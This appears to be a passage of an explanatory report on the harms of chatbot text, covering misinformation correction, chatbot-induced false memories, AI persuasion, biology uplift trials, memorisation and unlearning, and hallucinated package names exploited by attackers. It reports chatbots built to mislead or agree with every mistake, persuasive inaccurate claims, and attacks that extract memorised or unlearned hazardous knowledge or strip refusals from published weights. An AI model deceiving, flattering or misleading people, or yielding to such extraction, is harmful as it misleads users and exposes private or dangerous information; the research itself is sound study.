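People can accept a retraction and still reason from the retracted claim, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. In *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (1994), Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report said a closet contained cans of paint and gas cylinders, and a later one said the closet had been empty. When the researchers asked what might have caused the explosions, many people still mentioned the paint or the gas, although most of them could remember the correction.

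The usual explanation is that a retraction takes away the cause of an event without supplying another. Once people are told that the closet was empty and held no gas cylinders, they have no other explanation for the explosion, so they fall back on the retracted one. Johnson and Seifert found that people relied on the retracted claim much less if a later report pointed to another cause, such as arson.

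This may be one reason the corrections in the conspiracy experiment worked so well. The participant who worried about chemtrails learned that the trails are condensation, which explains what people see in the sky. A chatbot that only withdrew its earlier answer would not give people another explanation.

The two lines of research also use different questions. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues asked people directly whether a theory was true. Researchers studying continued influence usually ask about something that depends on the claim, like the cause of an explosion, and old information is more likely to affect those answers. The conspiracy experiment wouldn't have detected it if a person rated the chemtrail theory at 10% but still felt a little more suspicious the next time the government proposed to spray for mosquitoes.

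On average, the continued influence effect is small. Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky pooled 32 studies in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation in the Face of Correction* (2020) and found that corrections remove most, but not all, of the influence of misinformation. Corrections worked less well when people had heard the false claim several times, found its source credible, or received the correction after a delay. The meta-analyses that *Just the Facts* cites also found that corrections reliably help against conspiracy theories, but usually only modestly, and that the benefit often shrinks or vanishes among committed believers.

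Someone who consults the same trusted chatbot every day, and learns in March of an error it first made in January, would face all of Walter and Tukachinsky's unfavourable conditions for correction. Hardly any of those conditions applied to the participants who named a theory they were unsure about. The drop of 19.2 points is therefore probably close to the most a correction can achieve, and more than one usually does.

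### False memories

False memories are difficult to correct because a person who doubts a memory often has nothing to check it against, whereas someone who doubts a belief can look for better evidence. Two experiments have tested whether chatbots can create false memories. Both used older chatbots, so the results show that the effect is possible but are weak evidence of how strong it would be today.

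*Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories in Witness Interviews* (Samantha Chan, Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 200 people watched a video of an armed robbery. Most of them then answered questions about it, either on a form, to a chatbot with a fixed script, or to a chatbot running on a language model. The rest formed a control group. Five of the questions contained a false detail, such as a mention of the robbers' car when the robbers had come on foot. The language model also confirmed people's wrong answers and elaborated on them. People who talked to it formed more than three times as many false memories as the control group, and 1.7 times as many as those who answered the same questions on a form.

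A week later, the number of false memories in the language model's group had not changed. Political persuasion lost more than half of its effect, but over a month, so the difference may reflect the shorter interval. Nobody knows how many false memories a ten-month follow-up would have found.

*Slip Through the Chat* (2025), by many of the same researchers, tested memory of an article instead of a crime. After reading the article, 180 people either read an honest or misleading summary of it, discussed it with an honest or misleading chatbot, or did nothing further. The misleading summary produced some false memories of the article, and the misleading chatbot produced significantly more. Conversation therefore had a larger effect than plain text, as it did in the first measurements of political persuasion.

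Both experiments were small, with about 50 people per group in 2024 and 36 in 2025. The researchers also built the chatbots to mislead, so the results are a better guide to what a chatbot could do if it were hostile, or so eager to please that it agreed with every mistake, than to how often an ordinary one distorts someone's memory. Neither experiment tried to correct the false memories afterwards, which would have been the most important test of reversibility.

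Other research suggests that false memories can sometimes be reversed. In *Rich false memories of autobiographical events can be reversed* (2021), Aileen Oeberst and colleagues used suggestive interviews to plant false childhood memories. They then explained to participants that a memory can come from a family story or a photograph, and that repeated questioning can create one. Many of the false memories faded, and most of the true ones survived. The study did not involve chatbots, and the interviewers knew that they were looking for false memories. A police officer taking a witness's statement usually has no reason to suspect that the witness has discussed the crime with a chatbot, and the witness may already have identified someone in a line-up before anyone asks.

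### Noticing errors, passing them on and repeated use

The persuasion experiments suggest that readers often don't notice errors. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues checked the persuaders' claims and asked participants whether their partner had lied or made things up. Participants' answers were almost unrelated to the claims' accuracy (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be perfect agreement). Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people felt they had learned just as much from them. In the conspiracy experiment, people who heard the misleading case rated the chatbot's arguments more highly than people who heard the truthful case did, and their trust in AI rose more.

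The chatbot's failures were mostly not visible in these conversations, although Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian call such failures visible. The participants were paid volunteers with no particular reason to look anything up, and a user with something at stake might check more carefully. But the claims came quickly and in large numbers, and checking 37 of them would take most people an afternoon.

Knowing that a chatbot is meant to persuade them doesn't seem to protect people much. Participants in the voter experiments knew that the AI would try to change their minds, and many still shifted their views. Nature Asia's (2025) summary of the research mentions this awareness as a reason for caution, because real campaigns may not disclose that they are trying to persuade. It is unclear whether people would be easier or harder to persuade without a warning.

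Errors that people pass on to others are a separate problem because a correction has to reach those people too, but the evidence on sharing is more reassuring. In their fourth study, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had participants write a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and say how likely they would be to share it. After a chatbot argued against the theory, the share of people willing to post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points. After Claude Opus 4.6 argued for it, that share rose by about 9 points, though this result was borderline and could be due to chance. Gemini 3 Pro clearly raised belief in the theory, but there was no clear change in the share willing to post in its favour. People seem to be more careful about repeating a theory than about privately accepting it.

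However, these posts were imaginary, and people probably scrutinize a warning to a relative over dinner less than a public statement. Even a small rise in sharing also adds readers whom the researchers' correction would never have reached. Corrections are even less likely to reach people who read errors in AI-written articles, since they may not know that a chatbot was involved.

The largest gap in the evidence concerns repeated use. Each persuasion experiment measured the effect of one short conversation, or a handful on different issues, but many people talk to the same chatbot every day, and the effects could accumulate. For example, if one conversation moves someone by 9 points and 40% of the total effect remains a month later, a second conversation that adds another 9 points would bring the total to 9 + (0.4 × 9) = 12.6 points. If this continued every month, the total would level off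 at 9 ÷ (1 − 0.4) = 15 points after each conversation, falling to 6 points before the next. With daily conversations the total could be much higher, unless people got bored or had no further to move.

Nobody has shown that persuasion adds up like this. The second conversation might do nothing because the person has already heard the arguments, or it might stop the belief from fading. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues list this as a question for future research. Trials that followed chatbot users for weeks have mostly measured mood and dependence.

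An experiment on a fairly harmless belief could settle much of this. Researchers would have to expose people to the same falsehood over several months, correct it for half of them after a delay, and then test what everyone believed and what they had inferred from the falsehood.

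## Trials of whether chatbots help novices with dangerous biology

Dangerous instruction, one of the information hazards Bostrom described, is the clearest candidate for irreversible harm from text alone. The effects of persuasion fade, and a good rebuttal can remove a false belief, but someone who has learned from a chat model how to make a pathogen has true instructions that nobody can withdraw. If that person starts an outbreak, most of the people who die will never have seen the text.

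The size of the danger depends on uplift, which is how much better people do a task with an AI system than with other available resources. For example, if 6 in every 100 people who tried to make a pathogen would succeed with a search engine and 25 would succeed with a chat model, the model accounts for 19 of those 25 successes. If only 6 would succeed with the chat model, it adds nothing to their chances. Researchers can't tell these cases apart by reading the model's answers, so they have to compare people who have the model with people who don't.

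### The Active Site trial

The largest such comparison in a real laboratory took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Active Site, a non-profit that measures what AI can do in biology, recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 76 participants, chosen at random, could use only the internet, while the other 77 could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests.

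For eight weeks, participants could use a fully equipped laboratory for four hours a day. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how, so they had to find their own methods and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Staff who didn't know which group a sample came from judged whether it met the standard.

Together, the five tasks approximated the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus of a type that can't reproduce by itself. Participants could send the models photographs and ask unlimited questions, but they did all the laboratory work by hand, so the models worked much as text-only systems do.

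Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks, against five of the 76 without it. The results for single tasks, which Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* sets out, were a little better for the AI group in four cases out of five:

| Task | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring tiny volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
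| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The clearest difference was in growing cells, where the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Among people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with AI grew the cells, compared with 63% of those without, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. Hong and colleagues also split the four main tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on all but one of them.

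### Nine successes

Steph Batalis, who works on AI and biology at the research centre CSET, recommends asking what any AI safety test measured and what claims that supports (*What Did We Actually Measure?*, 2026). The trial's main result depends on nine people. If two more people with AI had finished, their group's success rate would have been 7.8%, higher than the other group's.

Hong and colleagues found that novices' success rate with AI was 0.79 times their rate without it, with an uncertainty interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with AI cutting a novice's chances by about three quarters or more than doubling them. The trial had too few successes to show whether AI helps, though its result is easy to misreport as "AI doesn't help".

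The tasks were much harder than the researchers had expected. They had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, a gap that 153 people would have been enough to detect. At the success rate they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence against a huge effect but weak evidence against a moderate one.

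Hong and colleagues then combined all five tasks in one statistical model to make use of the many successes on the easier tasks. They estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, but they estimated a probability of about 86% that AI helps at least a little. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the one they had planned in advance. Even so, a modest gain seems the most likely reading of the whole trial.

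The same model estimated a ratio of 1.3 for finishing all three core tasks. Applied to the 6.6% who finished without AI, that ratio would mean about 87 successes per thousand novices instead of 66. Whether such a modest gain is safe depends on how many people try, what they want to do, and what other obstacles they face.

Most experts had expected a much bigger effect. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) to predict the results. The median forecast was that 12% of the trial's participants would finish without AI and 27% with it. The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the results, at 30% and 40%, and the superforecasters' were closest, at 8% and 16%.

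Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was 0.3% before they knew the trial's results and 0.2% afterwards, and almost half of those who answered again didn't change their estimate. Such a small change was sensible, since the trial had only nine successes. When the forecasters were asked to imagine a later trial in which 25% of participants finished with AI and 5% without it, their median estimate rose to 0.7%. They therefore thought a fivefold increase in laboratory success would roughly double the danger, presumably because an attacker has other obstacles to overcome.

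### Bigger gains on a computer

AI helps novices much more when the work is entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices eight sets of hard problems related to biosecurity, some with up to 13 hours to work on them. According to the paper, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. That figure appears to be a ratio of odds, because accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is roughly three and a half times as high. The gain is large by either measure and very unlikely to be due to chance.

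On a test of practical virology problems, novices with AI scored 28%, while novices without it scored 5%. Expert virologists, who had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI, scored 22%. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests where the two groups could be compared. The models often scored higher alone than the novices did with their help, so the novices sometimes made the answers worse.

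The exact numbers may not be very reliable. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds did all of the written tests, some with AI and some without, and everyone knew when AI was being used. But the gain appeared in seven of the eight problem sets.

In the eighth set, a long virology design exercise, the researchers gave both groups the published paper that contained the key method. Novices with AI scored 53% and those without it 58%, which is no real difference. Zhang and colleagues suspect that, with the paper in hand, novices only had to read the method rather than search for it. If they are right, the models helped on the other sets mainly by finding and selecting knowledge, and could add little once novices had the right source. But the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions for this set, and the models sometimes refused to help.

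### Wrong advice or untrained hands

AI more than tripled novices' accuracy on computer-based tasks but had no clear effect on whether they could complete the laboratory work. The usual explanation is that novices lack tacit knowledge, meaning skills that are learned by practice and hard to put into words, such as keeping a sample free of contamination or recognizing unhealthy cells at a glance. If so, a chat model can describe every step correctly and still leave novices unable to carry out the work.

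In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) argue that untrained people usually lack skill more than knowledge, and that being able to describe a dangerous experiment doesn't mean being able to carry it out. They tested ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory on a harmless three-day task. Three of the five with ChatGPT succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. Ten people are far too few to establish whether ChatGPT helped, but the researchers did observe errors in its advice. In early sessions, a version that accepted visual and audio input repeatedly gave instructions to press a red button on machines that didn't have one.

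Some of the Active Site results support the same view. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, perhaps because a video can demonstrate careful hand technique. Over the weeks, participants with AI also came to see it as less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak of the biosecurity organisation SecureBio argue that the term “tacit knowledge” lumps together skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with a supervisor or weeks without one, and can learn to follow a written procedure reliably in weeks to months. Learning to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented takes years. They think the simplest routes to harm need only the basic skills,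 which large numbers of students acquire every year. If they are right, inexperience will delay attackers but not stop them.

The trial also partly supports Jia and colleagues. The researchers expected most beginners to fail at growing cells, because it depends on sterile technique and a trained eye, but 55% of the internet-only group succeeded. However, the participants, who lacked the teacher that students usually have, mostly failed at everything harder. They had eight weeks, which is at the short end of the times Jia and colleagues give, so the failures don't contradict those estimates.

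Researchers from SecureBio and the think tank RAND have shifted the argument by re-examining the trial's records (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). They read the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models, concentrating on the DNA task. Before starting any laboratory work, participants had to choose the right materials and method, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 participants with AI access who reached this step as having asked for the right materials. Only 12 finished the task, so it looked as if nearly everyone had a good plan and most then failed in the laboratory.

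The notebooks, however, showed that many people had asked for the right materials along with several wrong ones, and had then used the wrong ones. Only 29 of the 60 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded, so the success rate for the hands-on part may have been as high as 41%. The mid-2025 models had often given bad advice on the sort of problem they should be good at.

The 41% success rate probably overstates how well the whole group would have done with a workable plan. The 29 people who arrived at one may also have been the most careful in the laboratory, and the others might have failed even with the right materials. Both explanations seem to be partly right, because about half of the 60 had no workable plan, and 17 of the 29 who had one still couldn't carry it out.

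How much better models will help novices depends on how far participants were held back by wrong advice and how far by lack of practice. Better advice can't do much about lack of practice. But if wrong advice was a large part of the problem, each new model removes some of it, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that had misled participants. The newer models also cope better with badly worded questions, which beginners tend to ask. The study tested the advice but not what new participants could do with it, so the size of the improvement in a laboratory is still unknown. I expect a repeat of the trial to find a larger effect than the first.

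The forecasters expected only a small improvement. After seeing the 2025 results, they predicted that 7% of novices with AI would finish if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. They didn't have the evidence about bad advice when they made those predictions, which now look too cautious.

Making a chat model more accurate makes it safer for a man on warfarin, who could be harmed if it wrongly told him he can take ibuprofen. But in the Active Site trial, errors of the same kind kept people from finishing a procedure that an attacker might want to copy, so greater accuracy also removes some protection against attacks.

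Trials also go out of date quickly. Four new leading models came out while this trial was running, according to one of its researchers, in reflections published by METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems. The researcher suggests running such trials about twice a year and tightening a model's safeguards if a trial finds a danger. This makes sense only if the company can still change the model after release. If it can, a few months of extra risk may be tolerable as long as misuse is unlikely, though tighter safeguards can't undo answers the model has already given.

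### What Anthropic found among its users

Trials measure what volunteers can do when researchers ask them to try. The best public source on what people have tried outside trials is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers accounts the company shut down between December 2025 and August 2026. It describes five cases in which biologists used Claude for work that could also help a weapons programme. All of them were working scientists rather than novices, and several had state support. Anthropic doesn't claim that any of them meant to do harm.

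Much of what these researchers got from Claude was ordinary text. One, a customer of a service that secretly resold access to Claude, had it draft an entire grant application for poxvirus research in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and experimental design. Another exchanged thousands of messages with it over several weeks while planning bird flu experiments. Anthropic's filters confined all of those exchanges to its weakest models, and the company judged the uplift to be limited and mostly clerical.

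In the remaining cases, a group of virologists sought help with a grant application that Anthropic's filters blocked, and two researchers used Claude in the computational design of toxins and related molecules. Anthropic doesn't mention an agent product in the scientific work of any of the five, although it names its coding agent, Claude Code, in some of its conventional weapons cases. Someone may still have used one, and the design work must have involved running code. But drafting a proposal or planning an experiment needs only a chat window, so a rule that applied only to agents would have missed much of this work.

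The cases can't show how common such use is, because Anthropic chose the most notable ones it had caught. When it searched 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it considers adversarial, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. There is also no comparison group, so nobody knows how much slower these scientists would have been without Claude. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator of one reselling platform returned within days.

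### Skilled, determined and rare users

The Active Site trial addressed one threat, a beginner working alone in a laboratory. Anthropic's cases suggest that people with training are at least as important a threat, and they may get more out of the same model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, argues that people with some university biology can ask more precise questions and judge the answers better.

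Hong and colleagues make a similar point about their participants, who often lacked the background to recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. Testing this properly would be difficult because, as METR points out, experts are harder to recruit than beginners, success at original research is harder to define, and the work needs closer supervision.

An attacker's determination is just as hard to reproduce in a trial. Participants couldn't study between sessions or ask another person for help, and 40% of those with AI never sent it an image. Someone set on causing harm could practise for a year, pay for advice and learn how to get the best from several models. In other respects the trial was easier than real life, because it supplied the laboratory and all the materials, and participants didn't have to join the separate tasks into one working process. Some of these differences make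 the trial understate what an attacker could achieve and others make it overstate this, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

Any trial of this size can easily miss an effect that is limited to rare users. Suppose that one novice in 200 has the talent and patience to go from certain failure to success with a chat model's help. A group of 77 people would have only about a one in three chance of including such a person, and even then, nobody could tell the single extra success apart from luck. Yet 100,000 people who tried would include about 500 such novices.

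## Technical tests of removing released text and of software that uses it

When a company tightens a model's safeguards, the underlying information stays in the model, and a user may find another way to reach it. Researchers have tested whether developers can remove information from a model, and two mishaps in 2025 show how hard it is to remove published text from the web.

### How models memorise text

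During training, a language model repeatedly predicts the next word of a passage. The training program adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the right word slightly more likely. None of the weights stores a sentence the way a file does, but if a passage appears often enough in the training data, the adjustments can make each of its words the most likely continuation of the words before it. Someone who types the opening then gets the rest back more or less word for word, which researchers call memorisation.

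*Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that early studies recovered hundreds of exact passages of training text, some rare and sensitive, from models the researchers could only query. Later studies bypassed the safeguards of commercial models on a large scale and reconstructed some copyrighted books almost completely from models with published weights.

A model chooses its words partly at random, so one failed attempt to extract a passage proves little. Some researchers estimate how many attempts it would take. If the passage appears in one reply out of 200, someone asking by hand will probably give up before seeing it, but a short program that repeats the question will get it in about 200 tries on average.

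*Extracting books from production language models* (2026) tested four commercial models on fourteen books and recovered near-verbatim text, though the output often diverged from the book after part of the first chapter. Repeatedly asking Gemini 2.5 Pro to continue a book typically cost less than a dollar. The researchers treat their results as a loose lower bound, since a model may have memorised text that their method did not extract. They also warn against ranking the models or generalising to other books.

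Models memorise well-known books easily because the web holds so many copies and quotations of them. A model is much less likely to memorise a diagnosis that somebody mentioned once on a forum, but the early studies show that it can happen. If the person later deletes the post, a model already trained on it does not change.

### Unlearning and recovery

The surest way to remove information from a model is to train a new one without it, which is extremely expensive for a large model. Unlearning is cheaper. The developer trains the finished model further to make the chosen information less likely to appear, and usually adds some ordinary text so that the model keeps its other abilities. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey of these methods, concludes that selective forgetting is possible but that current solutions are immature. Most of them improve practicality, completeness or robustness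 by weakening one of the other two.

One variant puts examples of "forgetting" in the prompt, before the user's question, and leaves the weights unchanged. The information is still in the model, so this works only while the developer controls what goes into the prompt.

The usual test of unlearning is to ask the model for the information it was meant to forget. A model that can't answer may have lost the information, or it may only have stopped responding to that sort of question. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, distinguished these cases by asking for the same information in different languages and scripts. Across several families of multilingual models, how much a model seemed to have forgotten varied substantially with the language of the question. A developer could make a model unlearn a woman's home address, test it only in English,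 and leave the address available to anyone who asks in Hindi.

*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) tested four unlearning methods with multilingual questions and deliberate attempts to recover the removed knowledge. It too found that good results on ordinary questions don't ensure that a model will withhold the knowledge from someone trying to recover it. The paper also describes REBEL, a 2026 technique in which a second language model writes prompts to extract the knowledge and revises them over several rounds. REBEL's developers tested it on two standard benchmarks, one of which covers hazardous knowledge, and found that models could pass the usual tests and still reveal what they had supposedly forgotten.

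In these laboratory tests, the testers knew what they were looking for. An outsider who doesn't know that a model once held a certain address has less reason to search for it in six languages. Unlearning may therefore be good enough protection against accidental disclosure, which is most of what a private person has to fear from a chat model. It offers much less protection against someone who wants instructions for a pathogen and has months to look. In the earlier example of a company that may need to recall a dangerous explanation, unlearning would make a recall more likely to work, but it would help least against determined users, who pose the greatest risk.

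### Why nobody can recall published weights

When a company runs a model on its own servers, users don't have a copy of it. The company can quickly replace the model with a version that has undergone unlearning, add a filter in front of it, or switch it off. If a researcher finds a new way to recover hazardous information from the model, the company can soon block that method for all users.

Some developers publish the weights instead, so that anyone can download the model and run it. A hospital can use the model while keeping patients' records on its own computers, and outside researchers can study it closely. The developer can later take down its own download page and release a corrected version, but it has no list of who has the old file and no way to make them delete it. People who have the file can pass it on to others, run it without an internet connection and train it further, perhaps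 to weaken its refusals or restore what unlearning suppressed.

The developer therefore has to finish any unlearning before it publishes, and the recovery tests suggest that it can't be confident the unlearning worked. Attackers also have time, because a recovery method invented three years later will work on every copy of the old file. Publishing weights is strictly irreversible, but whether it leads to irreversible harm depends on what the model can reveal. For most models and most information, that is probably nothing very dangerous.

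### Shared conversations that search engines found

In 2025 thousands of people learned that their conversations with ChatGPT were on Google. Users could create a link to a conversation to send to a friend, and a checkbox let them make the conversation discoverable. Windows Central's *ChatGPT chats won’t show up on Google anymore* reports that as late as April 2025, OpenAI's help page said shared links would not show up in public search results. On 30 July the magazine Fast Company reported that shared links were showing up in Google's results.

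Morris (2025) reports that OpenAI removed the option within days and called it a short-lived experiment. Users had chosen to make these conversations discoverable and had seen a notice that they might appear in search results. Fortune (2025) reports that Google had indexed more than 4,500 of them, some highly personal. OpenAI conceded that the feature had created too many opportunities for mistakes. In August, conversations with xAI's chatbot Grok also appeared in Google's results.

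OpenAI marked the shared pages so that search engines would ignore them, and Google removed those it had already listed at OpenAI's request. But the Internet Archive, a non-profit that saves copies of web pages, had already stored more than 100,000 of the conversations, according to *ChatGPT Chats Were Indexed, Then Removed From Search, But Still Remain Online* (2025) by Growtika, a marketing agency. Growtika found CVs, business plans and personal confessions with real names attached. Separately, a researcher had scraped nearly 100,000 conversations. Cox's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google* (2025) describes alleged non-disclosure agreements and discussions of confidential contracts among them, along with many requests for LinkedIn posts.

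Removing the search results was worthwhile because a curious colleague is far more likely to search for a name on Google than to look through an archive. Most people who might have found a conversation by chance no longer will. But the removal did not affect copies that others had made, and nobody knows how many people besides that one researcher had saved a set.

Some of the exposed information is easy to make harmless. Growtika also found API keys, the passwords that programs use to identify themselves. An owner who hears about the leak can cancel a key in a minute, but there is no similar way to make a leaked confession harmless. The disclosures were real, although the figures count exposed conversations, not people harmed. The fault also lay in a website's sharing feature, and users had written many of the sensitive parts themselves. Still, a copy of a private fact is equally hard to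 retrieve whether a person or a model wrote it.

### False claims in AI-written articles

Software also copies text, and may pass on a mistake before any person has read it. In *When Generated Information Returns*, Liu (2026) simulated a small online community in which language models write articles that later become sources for other articles. Liu tracked 12 facts, each paired with a false version. For example, NASA held a briefing about Mars in Washington in 2015, and the false version put it in Houston.

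In each of five rounds, two AI writers each turned twelve short texts into an article for a general audience. Six of the texts gave the false version, two gave the true one, two provided shared background, and the experiment varied the last two. From the third round on, half of the writers received articles from the previous round in those two places, while the others received outside material of the same length. Liu ran this with four models and then had one of them, GLM, judge all 192 articles from the final round, including its own.

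Reusing earlier articles raised the share of articles that contained the complete false claim by 7.29 percentage points, while the share that openly endorsed it fell by 8.33 points. A typical article reported that most community posts placed the briefing in Houston while others placed it in Washington. The article endorsed neither location, but the next writer still received the word "Houston". A test that measured only whether a model endorses falsehoods would have scored reuse as an improvement.

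The counts for each model, out of 24 articles in each condition, show where the changes came from:

| Model | False claim present, no reuse | False claim present, reuse | Endorsed, no reuse | Endorsed, reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 24 | 24 | 3 | 6 |
| GLM | 22 | 22 | 7 | 3 |
| Qwen | 22 | 23 | 4 | 3 |
| Kimi | 17 | 23 | 8 | 2 |
| All four | 85 | 92 | 22 | 14 |

Six of the seven extra articles with the false claim came from Kimi. The counts for DeepSeek and GLM could hardly rise, because nearly all of their articles contained the claim anyway. That is unsurprising when the false version outnumbers the true one three to one in the incoming material.

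The rise in false claims has an uncertainty interval of about 2 to 14 points, but Liu calculated it from the differences between facts, so it doesn't show whether other models would behave like Kimi. The interval for the fall in endorsement runs from −23 to +6 points, which includes zero. A second AI judge counted fewer false claims and endorsements in both conditions, but its counts also showed false claims rising and endorsements falling.

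Liu also tested a correction by replacing the false detail in second-round articles with something vague, so that "place the event in Houston" became "place it in one location". The study then gave the edited articles to new writers. The correction barely helped, since in one set of trials 36 of 48 new articles repeated the false claim without rejecting it whether or not the detail had been removed. In the other set, 35 did so with the detail and 36 without it. The writers put "Houston" back because they could find it in the outside material.

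This part of the study is weaker than it looks. Two AI reviewers had to approve each edit, and they approved edits to only 28 of the 60 articles in the wider test, which covered three additional facts. The other 32 went to the new writers unchanged but still counted in the averages. Another weakness is that the new writers were DeepSeek and GLM, the two models for which reuse had made no difference to the number of false claims. For one of the additional facts, a false quotation, GLM repeated the claim in every follow-up article when the detail was there and in none when it wasn't.

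Still, the result illustrates the third condition for correction, that it reaches the people affected. Fixing one article does little if the next writer draws on five others with the same mistake. The study involved no real news sites or readers. Nobody has measured how often this happens on the web, where a writer might also find far more accurate sources than Liu's models did.

### Invented package names

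Programmers build much of their software from packages, which are pieces of code that other people have published. To install a package, they type its name, and their computer fetches whatever a public registry holds under that name. The two largest registries are PyPI, for Python, and npm, for JavaScript. Anyone with an email address can publish on them, and neither reviews a newcomer's first upload.

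Suppose a programmer asks a chat model how to convert a file, and the answer includes a command to install a package that doesn't exist. At first the mistake is harmless and easy to spot, because the installation fails with an error message. But models tend to make up the same plausible names repeatedly. An attacker can collect these names by asking models ordinary programming questions, then publish harmful code under one of them. The next programmer who gets the same answer and runs the command will install the attacker's code, without the error message that had been the only obvious sign of the mistake. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

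*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) measured how often models make up the names of software packages. Five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 each answered about 40,000 programming questions, and Churilov checked the packages they mentioned against the live registries. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the mentions were of packages that didn't exist when the model wrote the answer. An earlier study of models from 2023 and 2024 had found an average of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones, so nearly all the improvement has been in the worst models.

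All five models made up the same 104 names. Registering one of these names could therefore catch users of several companies' products, although the registries' rules block some of them.

Attackers have been slow to exploit this. Of 2,282 invented package names, 25 had an owner about six months later. One of those packages contained malware, and npm removed it. Two were empty. Churilov didn't inspect the contents of the other 22, and some may belong to researchers who registered the names to keep attackers from using them. The models also suggested at least 23 names under which the registries had previously found and removed malware.

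The study includes an accidental test of an information hazard Bostrom described, drawing an attacker's attention to the most useful facts. Churilov's list of names that all the models invent became public by mistake in April 2026 and stayed public until November. People registered about 1% of the names on the list and about 1% of the names that had never been published. That is mildly reassuring, but the archive copy of the list had only 20 downloads, so few attackers can have seen it. Churilov has taken the list down, but a copy someone else made is still online.

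These rates come from a laboratory test with one answer per question and no web search. In a 2025 test on 100 web-development tasks, the security company Trend Micro found that checking package names against a live index while the model worked resulted in the fewest invented packages, but did not eliminate them. Such a check can only establish that a package exists, so an invented name will pass once an attacker has registered it.

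A researcher named Lanyado published a harmless package under a name that models had invented, and people downloaded it more than 30,000 times in three months. According to the security company Aikido, the Chinese technology company Alibaba had copied the invented command into the instructions for one of its public projects.

The other name appeared by accident. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Charlie Eriksen traces it to October 2025, when somebody published 47 AI-written instruction files for coding agents, apparently without checking them. Two of the files contained an instruction to run a package called react-codeshift, a name that combined those of two real packages. Other people copied the files, and one translated them into Japanese. By January 2026, when Eriksen registered the name, 237 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub referred to it.

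After the first day, Eriksen's empty package was downloaded one to four times on most days. Eriksen, who works for Aikido, attributes these downloads to agents following the instructions. Download counts don't show whether an agent ran the command or a person pasted it, but either could have installed malware if an attacker had registered the package name first.

Eriksen made all 237 copies harmless at once by registering the name, without contacting any of their owners. The copies still contain the false text. This method works only if a defender registers the name before an attacker does. If an attacker registers it first, the registry can delete the package and prevent further installations, but it can't take back what the code has already copied from a programmer's computer.

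Web addresses have the same weakness. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, asked two small 2025 models for the addresses of services run by 913 well-known brands. *Phantom Squatting*, published in June 2026, reports that 37% of the 2.1 million addresses the models produced led nowhere, and 0.6% led to sites already known to be malicious. Unit 42 designed its questions to provoke mistakes, so ordinary users should see fewer.

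The team then watched for new registrations. In March 2026 somebody registered an address that the models had made up 23 days earlier, and used it to imitate a postal service's online shop and steal customers' payment details. In another case the gap was 51 days, and the site offered a fake postal app.

The frauds were real, but that doesn't show that language models caused them. A criminal imitating a bank would naturally choose the bank's name followed by "business", and a language model would naturally produce the same name. Someone had registered an address of that form 11 months before Unit 42's models produced it. The research also doesn't show that any victim reached one of the sites because a chatbot recommended it.

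### Programs that act on a model's answer

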